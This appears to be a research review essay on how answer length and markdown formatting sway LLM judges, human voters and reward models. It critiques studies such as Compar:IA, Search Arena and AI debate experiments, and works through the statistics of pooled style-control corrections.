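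The calculation could be the cause. Suppose answer A is 100 tokens longer than answer B, and a judge prefers A in both orders. When A comes first, the judge picks the first answer, and the length difference (first minus second) is +100. When B comes first, the judge picks the second answer, and the difference is −100. If the analyst leaves the difference at +100 for both verdicts, they cancel, and a judge that always chose the longer answer would get a correlation of zero. The paper does not specify whether the researchers reversed the sign.

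The results look like what this error would produce. If length had no effect on any judge and the signs were right, sampling error alone would typically produce correlations of about 0.016, positive or negative. The 21 published values average 0.0034. They are also very close to one another, although judges that disagree on many pairs should get different correlations by chance. If the sign had wrongly stayed the same, only pairs where the judge's verdict changed with the order would contribute. That happened on about 10% of MT-Bench pairs, which would make the typical correlation about 0.005. This doesn't prove that the error occurred, but the error explains the results better than length having no effect on any of the 21 judges.

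Katoch and colleagues did find an effect of length on the same benchmark in the regression described earlier. If their unit is one standard deviation of length, their coefficient implies a correlation of around 0.08, about eight times the largest value in the audit.

Norman and colleagues limit their conclusion to a single prompt and one way of measuring length. They also switched off or restricted built-in reasoning in the models that have it, which might matter because step-by-step prompts changed the padding scores. This can't explain the result for Llama, though, because Llama also favoured padding under a basic prompt. The researchers plan to release all of their roughly 541,000 verdicts with the order of the answers, so anyone could recompute the correlations.

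The audit includes GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which date from February and March 2026, but no padded pairs are available for these models to check the correlations against. Without such pairs, the audit is only weak evidence that judges no longer respond to length, or that they all respond alike.

Recent judges can also differ a lot in how much the order of the answers affects them, apart from any effect of length. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the first answer almost exactly half the time, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate was 12.5 percentage points away from half.

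### People and model judges

People favour longer answers on average, as Scale AI's win rates show, but it is hard to tell whether they do so more or less than model judges. Zhang and colleagues compared the lengths of winning and losing answers in three datasets. In Chatbot Arena, where visitors were the judges, winning answers were 20% longer, averaging 192 words against 160. In AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 was the judge, they were 36% longer. In UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 rated helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction-following separately, they were 13% longer.

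Zhang and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's preference for length is typically stronger than people's. But in their figures, whether GPT-4 or people show the stronger preference depends on the task GPT-4 was given. The three datasets also contain different answers by different models, so a fair comparison would require people and models to judge the same pairs.

In Soumik's small markdown test, described earlier, people chose markdown less often than most model judges did. One of the two annotators chose it 63% of the time and the other 50%. Soumik was one of the two, and excluded a third annotator who had picked the first answer all 30 times.

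The two agreed on 53% of the pairs, and chance would give about 50%. They may have had different tastes, or they may have seen little difference between the versions and chosen almost at random. A strong taste for or against markdown would have pushed a person's rate towards 100% or 0%, and neither rate was close to either. Having each person judge the same pairs again a few weeks later would further separate the two explanations, because people choosing by taste should mostly repeat their choices.

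It is easy to check whether a language model judges the same pair consistently. When Norman and colleagues repeated their MT-Bench pairs three to five times, the judges' verdicts had an average reliability of 0.94, where 1 means identical choices each time. The verdicts are therefore mostly stable, and the uncertainty in the judges' scores comes from which pairs were used.

### Do people differ in taste?

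*Diverging Preferences* (2024) offers direct but qualitative evidence that people disagree about style. The researchers looked at pairs of answers from two datasets on which annotators had disagreed. They developed a list of causes from 100 examples in each dataset, and three of them then classified another 50 from each. The causes included verbosity and format. Annotators as a group tend to favour long answers, but individuals often disagreed about how much detail, explanation or illustration they wanted.

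These explanations of why people disagreed are the researchers' interpretations. A disagreement over one pair also can't show that either person has a lasting preference, because what someone prefers may depend on the question. The same person may want a long explanation of a tax rule and a short answer about a train time.

Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) make the largest claim about individual differences, in *Personalized Benchmarking*. They ranked 20 models separately for each of the 115 Chatbot Arena users who had voted at least 25 times, then computed the rank correlation between each user's ranking and the ranking from everyone's votes. The average correlation was 0.04 with Bradley-Terry strengths and 0.43 with Elo ratings, which start every model at the same number and adjust it after each vote. They conclude that the overall ranking is a poor guide for most users.

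Few votes per person could produce most of this gap even if all users had the same taste. The users averaged 59 questions each. With 20 models and two models per vote, each model appears in about six of a typical user's votes, and in only two or three for the least active users. Suppose the models' true strengths have a standard deviation of 0.6 in log-odds, or about 100 rating points. A strength estimated from six votes has a standard error of about 0.8, larger than the differences it is supposed to measure. The expected correlation with the true ranking is then about

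$$\frac{0.6}{\sqrt{0.6^2 + 0.8^2}} = 0.6 .$$

For a user with 25 votes, it falls to about 0.4. Ties would lower both figures. The average of 0.43 for Elo ratings is therefore roughly what one would see if everyone agreed about the models but each person had voted too few times.

The Bradley-Terry average of 0.04 is too low for this explanation. Elo and Bradley-Terry use the same votes, and with so few of them both mostly reflect which models won and which lost, so a user's two rankings should be similar. A problem in the fitting therefore seems more likely than Gârbacea and colleagues' suggestion that Bradley-Terry captures individual preferences that Elo smooths away. For example, Bradley-Terry has no finite strength for a model that has won or lost every vote, which happens often with two to six votes per model. The software then returns large numbers whose order can be arbitrary.

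The researchers test whether the average correlation differs from zero. It would be more useful to compare it with the correlation expected if all users had the same tastes. One could shuffle the votes among the 115 users, keeping each user's number of votes the same, and recompute the rankings. If real users differed from the overall ranking more than the shuffled ones did, the extra difference would reflect differences between the users.

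Even differences between users' ratings may not reflect taste, because users ask about different subjects and a model may be better at one subject than another. Gârbacea and colleagues found that the topics users asked about and how they wrote their questions helped predict their ratings, reducing the error by 35% for Elo and 12% for Bradley-Terry compared with predicting the average. This might reflect the questions people ask more than what they like in an answer. The result also rests on only 18 held-out users, and the researchers used the error on those same users to choose the design of their prediction models. The study doesn't directly measure how much anyone prefers long or formatted answers.

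Scale AI has better data for comparing groups of people. It knows its participants' age, education and country, and it allows only one account per person. Its report gives the effects of length and formatting only for all participants combined. Participants with fewer than 20 comparisons account for 95% of all activity, so coefficients for each person would be very imprecise, but coefficients for each age group or continent would not. Outsiders can't do this analysis because Scale AI doesn't share the votes behind its rankings.

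A breakdown by group would also show whether the pooled coefficient is likely to hold for other populations. The participants' median age is 31, and 89% of them have at least some university education.

To separate taste from noise, an analyst can use the spread of people's estimated length coefficients, as described earlier:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\gamma_j) \approx t^2 + \overline{\text{se}_j^2} .$$

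A regression that estimates each person's preference for length should include the models' strengths and the kind of question, so that someone who mostly asks for code doesn't appear to prefer long answers. Fitting the first and second halves of each person's votes separately is also useful, since a lasting preference should appear in both.

The analysis of PRISM ratings by Chen, Zheng and Zhu comes closest to this standard. It found stable differences, so $t$ is probably above zero for people as well as for models, but the size of $t$ on the scale of Arena's coefficients is still unknown. An analysis of the votes of the 115 active Chatbot Arena users would probably detect a spread of 0.4 between people but could easily miss one of 0.2.

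## How much the effect differs by question type, difficulty and debate topic

A judge's average preference for formatting can hide large differences between topics. In *Judging the Judges*, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the markdown version of an answer every time in mathematics but had no overall preference in creative writing. The 50 formatting pairs cover five topics with ten questions each, so each score below is based on 20 verdicts, two for each of the topic's ten pairs. A score of 1 means the judge always chose markdown, and −1 means it always chose plain prose.

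| Topic | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4 | Llama 3.3-70B | GPT-4o | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | +0.90 | +0.80 | +1.00 | +0.70 | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Mathematics | +1.00 | +0.95 | +1.00 | +0.25 | +0.35 | +0.71 |
| Coding | +0.85 | +0.85 | +0.90 | +0.40 | −0.15 | +0.57 |
| Following instructions | +0.80 | +0.60 | +0.50 | +0.55 | +0.35 | +0.56 |
| Creative writing | +0.25 | +0.40 | 0.00 | +0.10 | −0.45 | +0.06 |

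The individual scores are imprecise because a judge with no preference could easily score 0.4 or −0.4 by chance, and the real uncertainty is larger because the 20 verdicts cover only ten pairs. But all five judges have their lowest score in creative writing, which is much better evidence than any single score. The main weakness is that they all read the same ten creative-writing pairs, and another ten might have given a different average.

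A rough test on the table's 25 scores suggests that the model doesn't need a separate term for each combination of judge and topic ($w_{jq}$) once it includes a departure for each judge ($u_j$) and each topic ($v_q$). Differences between judges account for 43% of the variation in the scores and differences between topics for 42%. The remaining 15% is about what sampling error would produce. So nine numbers (an average, four departures for judges and four for topics) describe these results about as well as 25 would. However, twenty verdicts per cell are too few to rule out moderate combination effects, and several scores are at or near the maximum of 1.

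Creative writing accounts for most of the variation between topics. The averages for the other four topics only run from 0.56 to 0.76.

### Is the markdown preference a bias?

Soumik calls the judges' preference for markdown a bias because people chose markdown only 57% of the time on a sample of the same pairs. But when he discusses topics, he suggests that judges may be responding to a real gain in readability in technical answers. The human results don't show which explanation is right, because he doesn't break them down by topic. If the 30 pairs were spread evenly across topics, each topic would have 12 human verdicts, with a margin of error of about 28 percentage points.

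Headings and bullet points may make a calculation easier to follow but spoil a story. If so, a judge with the same bias toward markdown in every topic would still favor it more in mathematics than in fiction. The pattern across topics therefore doesn't show that the judges' bias varies.

Differences between judges within a topic are more informative, because both judges read the same pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro scores higher than GPT-4o in all five topics, by 0.45 to 1.00. In coding, Gemini strongly prefers markdown and GPT-4o is close to neutral, so at least one of them must weight formatting differently from a typical reader.

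Researchers could measure readability directly and fairly easily by asking people a question about one version of a text, chosen at random, and recording their speed and accuracy. If markdown helped readers in mathematics but not in creative writing, much of the variation between topics would be justified.

### Formatting in the Compar:IA votes

The preprint that Zilinskas and colleagues released on 30 September 2026 has the most detailed breakdown for human judges. It covers 137,293 decisive votes on French-language conversations. The researchers measured only the text visible at the time of the vote, which excludes anything added later in the 11% of conversations that continued.

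The table shows the percentage change in the odds of winning for a difference of one standard deviation. All three columns account for which models wrote the answers.

| Feature | On its own | With the other formatting features | With length and language added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | +27.0 | +19.0 | +11.0 |
| Headers | +22.3 | +9.1 | +6.8 |
| Lists | +16.8 | +6.6 | +1.7 (not significant) |
| Emoji | +8.8 | +3.5 | +3.3 |
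| Code blocks | +4.8 | +0.8 (not significant) | +2.4 |
| Length | – | – | +8.3 |

Vocabulary variety, measured as the share of different words within a moving window, had a larger coefficient than either bold type or length (+16.8%). It is nearly unrelated to length in these data, and style control usually leaves it out.

#### Subjects and tasks

Zilinskas and colleagues fitted the formatting regression separately for 14 subjects with at least 2,500 votes each. The estimate for bold type was positive in all of them, from +15.0% in education to +63.7% in politics and government, compared with +22.3% overall. The intervals for three of the smaller subjects included zero.

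The true effect probably varies between subjects with a standard deviation below 0.1 in log-odds. The estimates have a standard deviation of about 0.10, but that includes sampling error. Judging by the width of the overall interval, the estimate for a subject with 2,500 votes would have a standard error of roughly 0.10. Politics may be a real exception, but it has the highest of 14 estimates, so some of its lead is likely to be luck.

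The next table groups the votes by task, such as explanation, summary or translation, regardless of subject. It gives the percentage change in odds for each task, with an asterisk where the 95% interval excludes zero.

| Task | Bold | Code blocks | Lists | Headers | Emoji | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | +26.7* | −1.0 | +14.4* | +7.3* | +0.9 | 44,870 |
| Writing | +15.1* | −6.1* | +3.8 | +9.6* | +11.5* | 12,587 |
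| Code | +28.1* | +13.1* | +2.5 | +6.3 | +0.6 | 9,749 |
| Ideas | +19.1* | +6.4 | +3.2 | +13.3* | −2.1 | 4,408 |
| List or table | +7.8 | +16.8* | −3.3 | +16.9* | +13.1* | 2,956 |
| Summary | +34.7* | −4.5 | +2.0 | +10.2 | +5.7 | 2,943 |
| Advice | +38.9* | −1.5 | −1.6 | −0.7 | −0.2 | 2,618 |
| Translation | −11.8 | +23.2* | +12.1 | +3.0 | +5.5 | 2,451 |
| Mathematics | +16.3 | +10.3 | +4.7 | +1.5 | +7.2 | 1,472 |

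Translation is the only task where the effect of bold type clearly differs from the rest. If we estimate each standard error from the number of votes, the effects for the other eight tasks differ no more than they would by chance (p is about 0.3). With translation included, the estimated spread between tasks is about 0.07 in log-odds. One coefficient for bold type would therefore work reasonably well for most tasks.

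It would work poorly for code blocks. Besides the opposite estimates for coding and writing noted earlier, the estimates for tables and translation are positive, with intervals that exclude zero. Code blocks may help in translation because they set the translated text apart for copying. These fits are exploratory, with 45 estimates and no adjustment for multiple tests, and the task labels come from crude keyword rules.

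The fits for each task also leave out length. If longer answers help more in advice than in translation, some of that difference will appear in the coefficients for bold and lists. The units could also create differences between tasks, because one standard deviation of code blocks is a much larger number of blocks in programming than in fiction.

#### Short and long answers

The length coefficient varied most when Zilinskas and colleagues grouped the votes by answer length. One standard deviation of extra length was associated with 44.6% higher odds among shorter answers and 6.3% higher odds among longer ones.

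Much of this gap may come from measuring length as a raw difference in tokens. An extra 300 tokens doubles a 300-token answer but lengthens a 1,500-token one by only a fifth. If readers respond to proportional differences, the coefficient per token would be much larger for question types with short answers, even if readers' taste for length were the same across all types. Before fitting separate coefficients for question types, an analyst should check whether a better measure of length makes the differences smaller.

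The length effect also depends on which votes are included. In about a fifth of the votes, the user had chosen which models to compare. Restricting the analysis to randomly paired models lowered the length coefficient from +8.3% to +5.0% but hardly changed the coefficient for bold type.

#### Longer conversations

Bold type mattered less when a person had more than one exchange with the models before voting. In the regression with formatting alone, bold type raised the odds of winning the vote by 30.1% after one exchange and by 7.4% after two or more. When the regression also included length and language, the increases were 15.8% and 3.1%. The length coefficient fell only from 10.9% to 7.7%, which could be due to chance.

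Zilinskas and colleagues suggest that bold type and headings may help readers most when they know little else about the models, and that later replies give them other evidence. They present this as a hypothesis because users decide whether to continue a conversation.

The drop may also have a simpler explanation. The researchers add up the formatting in all of a model's replies and use the same unit for short and long conversations, but ten extra pieces of bold type are easier to miss across five replies than in one. A proportional measure would show how much of the drop remains.

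In the same results, the pooled estimate for all conversations, +22.3%, lies (in log-odds) about two-thirds of the way from the figure for longer conversations to the figure for shorter ones. Longer conversations therefore have about a third of the weight, although they supply only 11% of the votes. One would expect this if the totals of bold type differ more in longer conversations.

#### Comparison with outside benchmarks

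Controlling for formatting, length and language together moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. Compar:IA's live leaderboard uses more recent votes and its own version of style control. Turning that control on moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th.

To see whether such changes improve the ranking, Zilinskas and colleagues compared it with seven capability benchmarks that don't use arena votes. Controlling for formatting slightly lowered the rank correlation with each benchmark, whereas it should usually have raised it if formatting were pure bias. For the broadest benchmark, the Epoch Capabilities Index, the rank correlation fell from 0.717 to 0.703, and controlling for all the features lowered it to 0.635.

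None of these drops is statistically clear, because each comparison covers only 10 to 38 models. The seven results aren't independent, because many models appear in several benchmarks. Agreement with LMArena's rankings rose slightly after the formatting control, but those rankings also come from human preferences.

The benchmarks are an imperfect standard, since a model that is good at difficult mathematics may not write a good letter. A fairer test would match tasks, for example by correcting only the coding votes and comparing the result with a coding benchmark. The full correction raised the correlation with the coding benchmark Aider Polyglot from 0.382 to 0.539, but that correction was pooled and the result rests on ten models. So the benchmarks don't support the pooled correction, and we can't yet tell from them whether corrections by task would do better.

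### Length by type of search query

*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence on length because it uses Arena's normalised differences and checks its question labels. Its dataset contains about 12,650 votes that visitors cast between March and May 2025 on models that search the web before answering. GPT-4.1 sorted the questions by purpose, and its labels agreed well with human labels (a kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

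The length coefficient was 0.334 over all questions and 0.156 for factual lookups, such as a request for a date or a price. Between two otherwise evenly matched answers, one that was one unit longer would win about 58% of the time overall and 54% of the time on factual lookups. The coefficient was statistically significant for every question type and smallest for factual lookups.

Factual lookups made up 19% of the questions. If they also had 19% of the weight in the regression, the coefficient for the other questions would be about 0.38. A gap of 0.22 is larger than chance would usually produce with this many votes, even after doubling the variance as in the earlier calculations.

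The difference could arise without bias, because extra text adds little to the short answer a lookup needs, whereas an analysis can gain from another argument or example. Miroyan and colleagues found that answers averaged 168 words for lookups and 393 for analyses.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the length coefficient reflects better content. If extra text adds nothing to a lookup answer, and people's bias towards length is the same for every type of question, that bias is 0.156. More than half of the 0.38 for other questions would then reflect better content, and style control would mostly be removing quality there. If extra text makes lookup answers worse, the bias is larger than 0.156 and less of the 0.38 reflects better content. Controlled pairs for each type of question could replace the first assumption with a measurement.

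The effect of citations also varies by question type. The number of cited sources had a coefficient of 0.209 overall, with the largest effect for analysis questions and no significant effect for guidance questions, which include troubleshooting.

Miroyan and colleagues used a language model to check whether each cited page supported the claim attached to it in about 800 conversations. In their regression, supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27. This is some evidence of bias, since users seem to favor answers with citations whether or not the citations support the claims. However, irrelevant citations may be more common in answers that are better in other ways, and the regression can't rule this out.

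### Difficulty

Length can change more verdicts on hard pairs than on easy ones even if its coefficient is the same for both. Suppose padding the worse answer lowers the log-odds that a judge picks the better one by 0.5. If the judge would have picked the better answer 95% of the time on an easy pair, that rate falls 3 points, to 92%. On a hard pair with a starting rate of 60%, it falls 12 points, to 48%.

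Difficulty can also reduce a judge's sensitivity to quality, $a_j$. A judge that can't follow a proof has little besides presentation to judge it by. The ratio $\gamma_j/a_j$ then rises even though $\gamma_j$ stays the same. AlpacaEval's difficulty term covers neither possibility.

Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, offer some indirect evidence. Their judge was Qwen 3 4B, a small open model that can either answer at once or write out its reasoning first. It compared pairs of answers from RewardBench, in which one answer is known to be better. For questions with verifiable answers, they had another model make the worse answer more verbose, then measured the judge's consistency, or how often its verdict stayed the same.

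Average consistency was 73.86% without reasoning and 83.48% with it. These averages combine two very different categories. "Chat Hard" contains pairs with subtle differences, and "Reasoning" contains problems where an answer is right or wrong.

To interpret the figures, we need to know how easily the judge's verdicts change. Jayarao and colleagues also tested adding an irrelevant sentence, for example that one of the assistants volunteers at an animal shelter. The table compares the share of verdicts that changed in each test.

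| Judge and category | Accuracy without changes | Verdicts changed by padding | Verdicts changed by an irrelevant sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning, Chat Hard | 60% | 41% | 16% |
| No reasoning, Reasoning | 77% | 12% | 16% |
| With reasoning, Chat Hard | 79% | 28% | 11% |
| With reasoning, Reasoning | 96% | 5% | 3% |

Padding changed many more verdicts than the irrelevant sentence did in the Chat Hard category, but not in Reasoning. This fits the idea that length matters more when the judge can't easily tell which answer is better. But the length coefficient isn't necessarily larger in Chat Hard, because the same coefficient would change more verdicts where the judge is less certain.

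A changed verdict may have gone against the padded answer, so a judge that disliked padding would also look inconsistent. The categories differ in subject as well as difficulty, and the two tests used different samples of questions. Jayarao and colleagues also call these consistency figures accuracy. If they are accuracy, padding lowered it by less than one point in Chat Hard without reasoning, and the evidence for an effect of difficulty largely disappears.

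Step-by-step reasoning made this judge more consistent, whereas Soumik's step-by-step prompt tended to increase the preference for padding. These results are compatible because reasoning helped the judge find the better answer in RewardBench, while the two answers in each of Soumik's pairs were equally good. Reasoning may therefore make length matter less by making judges more sensitive to quality, without reducing their preference for length itself.

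A direct test would vary difficulty and length separately. The lists of statements about the Moon described earlier would suit this test because the quality of each list is known. Researchers could make the gap in quality large or small, choose at random which answer to elaborate, and estimate the length coefficient for each size of gap. They could also make it harder for the judge to tell the answers apart by replacing familiar facts with obscure ones.

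### Longer arguments in debates

In a debate, one of the two sides is usually wrong. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had two language models debate questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only their arguments and the passages they quoted.

The researchers noticed the effect of length while trying to improve the debaters. In one method, a second model criticised an argument and the debater rewrote it. The rewritten arguments won more often, but they were also much longer, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the extra length was responsible.

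Khan and colleagues told Claude 2.1 and GPT-4 Turbo to write arguments of 100, 200 or 300 words. This gave six debaters, which competed in a tournament over 291 questions with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. Debaters with higher word targets earned higher ratings. Khan and colleagues conclude that the judge favours longer arguments even when their quality is lower.

In the tournament, asking a debater for more words helped it win, but this may be because a longer argument has room for more evidence, rather than because the judge favors length itself. In another of their experiments, judges were more accurate when debaters could quote the story as well as argue, so extra room for quotations could help even an unbiased judge.

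Each debater argued for both the right and the wrong answer, so one could estimate the advantage of extra words separately for each side. If extra words help both sides equally, the judge gains nothing from them overall, but if they help the right side more, they contain useful information. The advantage on the wrong side still wouldn't be a pure measure of bias, because a longer false argument can include more misleading quotations.

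For their main experiments, Khan and colleagues limited length instead of correcting for it. They asked debaters for 100 words, generated several candidates and rejected any shorter than 70 words or longer than 150. When too few candidates were acceptable, they truncated the longer ones. Limiting length is simpler than style control and needs no assumption about quality, but one argument could still be twice as long as the other.

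Selecting among candidate arguments could also push their length towards the upper limit. The strongest debaters generated up to 32 candidates and used the one that GPT-4 Turbo, which was also the main judge, rated most persuasive. If GPT-4 Turbo favours longer arguments, the selected ones will tend to be longer than average. A narrower range of permitted lengths would limit this effect.

### Length coefficients for debate topics

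Khan and colleagues used only science-fiction stories, so their results can't show whether the effect of length differs by topic. The stories also remove the influence of judges' own opinions, since few judges have a view on the plot of an obscure story. Those opinions matter in many debates, such as those on immigration or nuclear power, where many judges already have a view.

A regression for debates needs a term for these opinions. If debater A defends one side of topic $t$ before judge $j$, the log-odds that A wins are

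$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_A - \beta_B + \pi_{jt} + \gamma_{jt}\,z ,$$

where $\pi_{jt}$ is how far the judge leans towards A's side before reading anything. If the debaters swap sides, $\pi_{jt}$ changes sign while the difference in their skill stays the same. Running each debate both ways therefore separates the judge's opinion from the debaters' skill.

Leaving out $\pi_{jt}$ can make the length coefficient seem smaller on a topic where the judge strongly favours one side than on a topic where it favours neither, even if $\gamma_{jt}$ is the same for both. Suppose two equally skilled debaters argue each side equally often. If the judge would pick its favoured side 73% of the time with arguments of equal length, the estimated coefficient is about 21% too small. If it would pick that side 88% of the time, the estimate is about 58% too small.

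Once opinions are accounted for, I expect the effect of length and formatting to differ less between debate topics than between tasks such as coding and fiction. Every debate asks for the same kind of text, so debate topics resemble the subjects in the Compar:IA votes more than the tasks. The effect of bold type varied only modestly across those subjects.

The low length coefficient for factual lookups suggests an exception: length probably affects judgments less in debates that a single fact can settle than in debates about policy, where both sides have many considerations to present. Part of that difference would be deserved, because a longer argument about policy can add more relevant considerations. This extrapolates from people reading chatbot answers to judges reading arguments, and results from a few hundred debates could overturn it.

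A proper study could assign word targets at random, independently of topic and side. With about 800 verdicts per topic, each length coefficient would have a standard error of around 0.1, so 20 topics would take 16,000 verdicts. The verdicts should come from many debates. Asking 800 judges about one debate would give a precise estimate of how they respond to those two arguments, but it couldn't isolate the effect of their length.

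## What a pooled correction does to a single verdict

Over thousands of verdicts, the errors of a pooled correction can cancel, but a debate held to settle one question may produce only one verdict. Suppose judge $j$ compares two arguments whose style difference is $z$. Style control subtracts $\hat\gamma z$ from the judge's log-odds, where $\hat\gamma$ is the pooled coefficient. If the judge's own coefficient is $\gamma_j$ and all of it is bias, the right amount to subtract is $\gamma_j z$. The correction therefore leaves an error of

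$$(\gamma_j - \hat\gamma)\,z .$$

More verdicts from other judges make $\hat\gamma$ more precise, but they don't bring it any closer to $\gamma_j$.

For example, suppose a judge has a 60% chance of picking the longer of two arguments, which is a log-odds of 0.41. The style difference is one unit and the pooled coefficient is 0.5. Subtracting 0.5 gives −0.09, or a chance of about 48%, so the correction takes the win from the longer argument and gives it to the shorter one. Whether that is right depends on the judge:

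| Judge's own coefficient | Right chance for the longer argument | Chance after the pooled correction | Effect of the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 62% | 48% | Wrong winner |
| 0.5 | 48% | 48% | Exact |
| 0.9 | 38% | 48% | Right winner, but too small a change |

All three judges started from the same 60%, so an analyst can't determine which row applies from the verdict alone. If part of a judge's coefficient reflects better content in longer arguments, even subtracting that judge's own coefficient removes too much.

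### When correcting does harm

Without a correction, the error is $\gamma_j z$. If the pooled coefficient is positive, the correction makes the error larger whenever $\gamma_j < \hat\gamma/2$. In the example, this happens for any judge with a coefficient below 0.25, including some who weakly favour longer arguments.

If the judges' coefficients follow a normal distribution with mean $m$ and standard deviation $t$, and the pooled coefficient equals $m$, the correction increases the error for a share $\Phi(-m/2t)$ of judges, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. For a style difference of one unit, the mean squared error is $m^2+t^2$ without the correction and $t^2$ with it.

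| Spread divided by mean ($t/m$) | Judges for whom correcting does harm | Fall in mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2% | 94% |
| 0.5 | 16% | 80% |
| 1 | 31% | 50% |
| 2 | 40% | 20% |

The correction lowers the mean squared error in every row because it helps most with the judges who have the largest biases. It is therefore still worth applying when correcting many unknown judges, but the average improvement doesn't guarantee a more accurate result for a single judge.

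The correction also does worse on the verdicts it reverses than the table suggests. In the worked example, reversing the verdict is right only if the judge's coefficient is above 0.41. With the third row's mean and spread of 0.5, about 42% of judges are below that. The correction reverses only fairly close verdicts, where even a modest error in the coefficient can produce the wrong winner.

The limited evidence on model judges suggests that the spread between judges is about as large as the mean effect, or somewhat larger. In the padding test in *Judging the Judges*, the five judges' average preference was about 0.4 in log-odds, and so was the spread between them. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, the coefficients for the fifteen judges of its lists of statements about the Moon run from −0.98 to 1.78, with a mean of 0.51. Five are below half the mean: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1, Claude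 Opus 4.8, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. Subtracting the mean from all fifteen would reduce the mean squared coefficient by about 35%.

These coefficients assume that elaborate answers are no better than terse ones, which is close to true for these lists. Some of the estimates are rough because Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 each judged only one set of lists, but the five judges with the largest coefficients are all small or inexpensive models, and most of the stronger models have coefficients near zero. A correction averaged mainly over cheap judges would probably overcorrect an expensive one. The paper warns that mixing two judges in a model with a single bias coefficient "backfires", but it gives no figures.

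Some judges need a correction in the opposite direction. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. It measured how often each model scored a correct solution above an incorrect one, first with a correct solution of ordinary length (171 words on average) and then with a verbose version (477 words). An older model did much better when the correct solution was verbose, while several newer ones did worse. The newer models' developers had trained them on data chosen to remove a preference for length, and apparently overcorrected. Subtracting a typical length bonus from these models' scores would make them even more likely to reject a correct but wordy solution. Part of the newer models' penalty may be deserved, though, because the small language model that wrote the verbose versions could have added mistakes.

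### A judge's own coefficient is also an average

Replacing the pooled coefficient with the judge's own coefficient, $\gamma_j$, removes the error from differences between judges. But $\gamma_j$ is an average over the questions the judge has seen. If the effect of style on this question is $\gamma_{ji}$, an error of $(\gamma_{ji}-\gamma_j)z$ remains.

GPT-4o-mini's verdicts on LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs in which people have marked the better answer, suggest that this error can be large. In the Neighbor subset, the worse answer is meant to look attractive. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* reports that GPT-4o-mini preferred the longer answer in 40% of these pairs, although the longer answer was better in only 13%. In the Natural subset, the figures were 55% and 56%. A coefficient averaged over both subsets would correct too little in Neighbor and needlessly distort verdicts in Natural.

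A regression on length and formatting, using the human labels, raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy in Neighbor from 58% to 86% and left it almost unchanged in Natural (94% before, 93% after). The gain in Neighbor may not be strong evidence for fitting the correction to the material, because always picking the shorter answer would be right about 87% of the time there. The regression may have learned little more than that rule, which would fail on most other questions.

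The kind of extra length may matter too. Gemini 2.5 Pro strongly favoured padded answers in *Judging the Judges*, but its coefficient for elaboration in the Moon lists was only 0.22. The two tests used different prompts as well as different text, so either could explain the difference. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* reports a coefficient of 1.74 for the small model Llama-3.1-8B on statements about programming. It gives the same judge's Moon coefficient as 1.78 in one place and 0.99 in another, so it is unclear whether the topic mattered.

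Splitting a correction by type of question can help a little. *CHARM* (2025) corrects a different bias, the tendency of reward models to overrate answers from particular language models. It used GPT-5 to sort the prompts into six types and estimated a correction for each. A reward model trained on the resulting data scored 0.9 points higher on the benchmark RM-Bench than one trained with a single correction, but the paper kept the single correction as its main method because it is simpler. Even a correct coefficient for each type would still be an average over the questions of that type.

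### Verdicts without a margin

The worked example started from a 60% chance, but many judges report only which side won. A win for the longer argument could reflect a 51% chance or a 99% chance. Subtracting 0.5 from the log-odds reverses the verdict at 51% but hardly changes the probability at 99%.

For bare verdicts, a style coefficient describes groups of debates. If two debaters are equally strong and one always writes one unit more, a coefficient of 0.5 means that the longer argument wins about 62 debates in 100 instead of 50. If length never makes the longer argument lose a debate it would otherwise have won, 12 of those 62 wins, or about a fifth, are due to length. A ranking can correct for this by subtracting 12 wins from the wordier debater's total. The same correction can't be applied to a single verdict, because a bare verdict is either a win or a loss and the regression doesn't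 identify which 12 debates length decided.

The corrected probabilities in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* depend on the strength of the model and the difficulty of the instruction, not on the judge's opinion of the particular answer. If a model wrote a good answer and a poor one to the same instruction, the formula would give both the same corrected probability. That is acceptable for a win rate, because good and bad answers average out over 805 instructions, but it makes the formula unsuitable for deciding which of two answers is better.

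Correcting an individual verdict requires a margin that reflects the actual answers. Some language models expose the probabilities they assign to the tokens "A" and "B", which give the log-odds directly. Otherwise, an analyst can run the judge repeatedly. If the longer argument wins 12 runs out of 20, its estimated chance of winning is 60%, but the log-odds have a standard error of about 0.46, almost as large as the correction. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 takes about 400 runs. Repeated runs also measure only the randomness in the model's output, which is small for many judges. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, GPT-4o-mini changed only 8% of its verdicts on a second run with its randomness setting at 1.

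### Post-hoc Reward Calibration

Reward models avoid this difficulty because they give each answer a numerical score, so every comparison comes with a margin. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, use these margins to correct individual comparisons, with a separate correction for each reward model. If $r$ is an answer's score, $\ell$ its length in characters and $\hat g(\ell)$ the score that the model typically gives to answers of that length, the corrected margin is

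$$\big(r_A - r_B\big) - \big(\hat g(\ell_A) - \hat g(\ell_B)\big).$$

Local regression is used to estimate $\hat g$. For each length, it fits a straight line to the scores of answers with similar lengths, weighting the closest ones most, then refits the line with less weight on outliers. The result is a curve, so an extra 100 characters can matter more for short answers than for long ones. Instead of using human labels, the method assumes that true quality is unrelated to length across the dataset.

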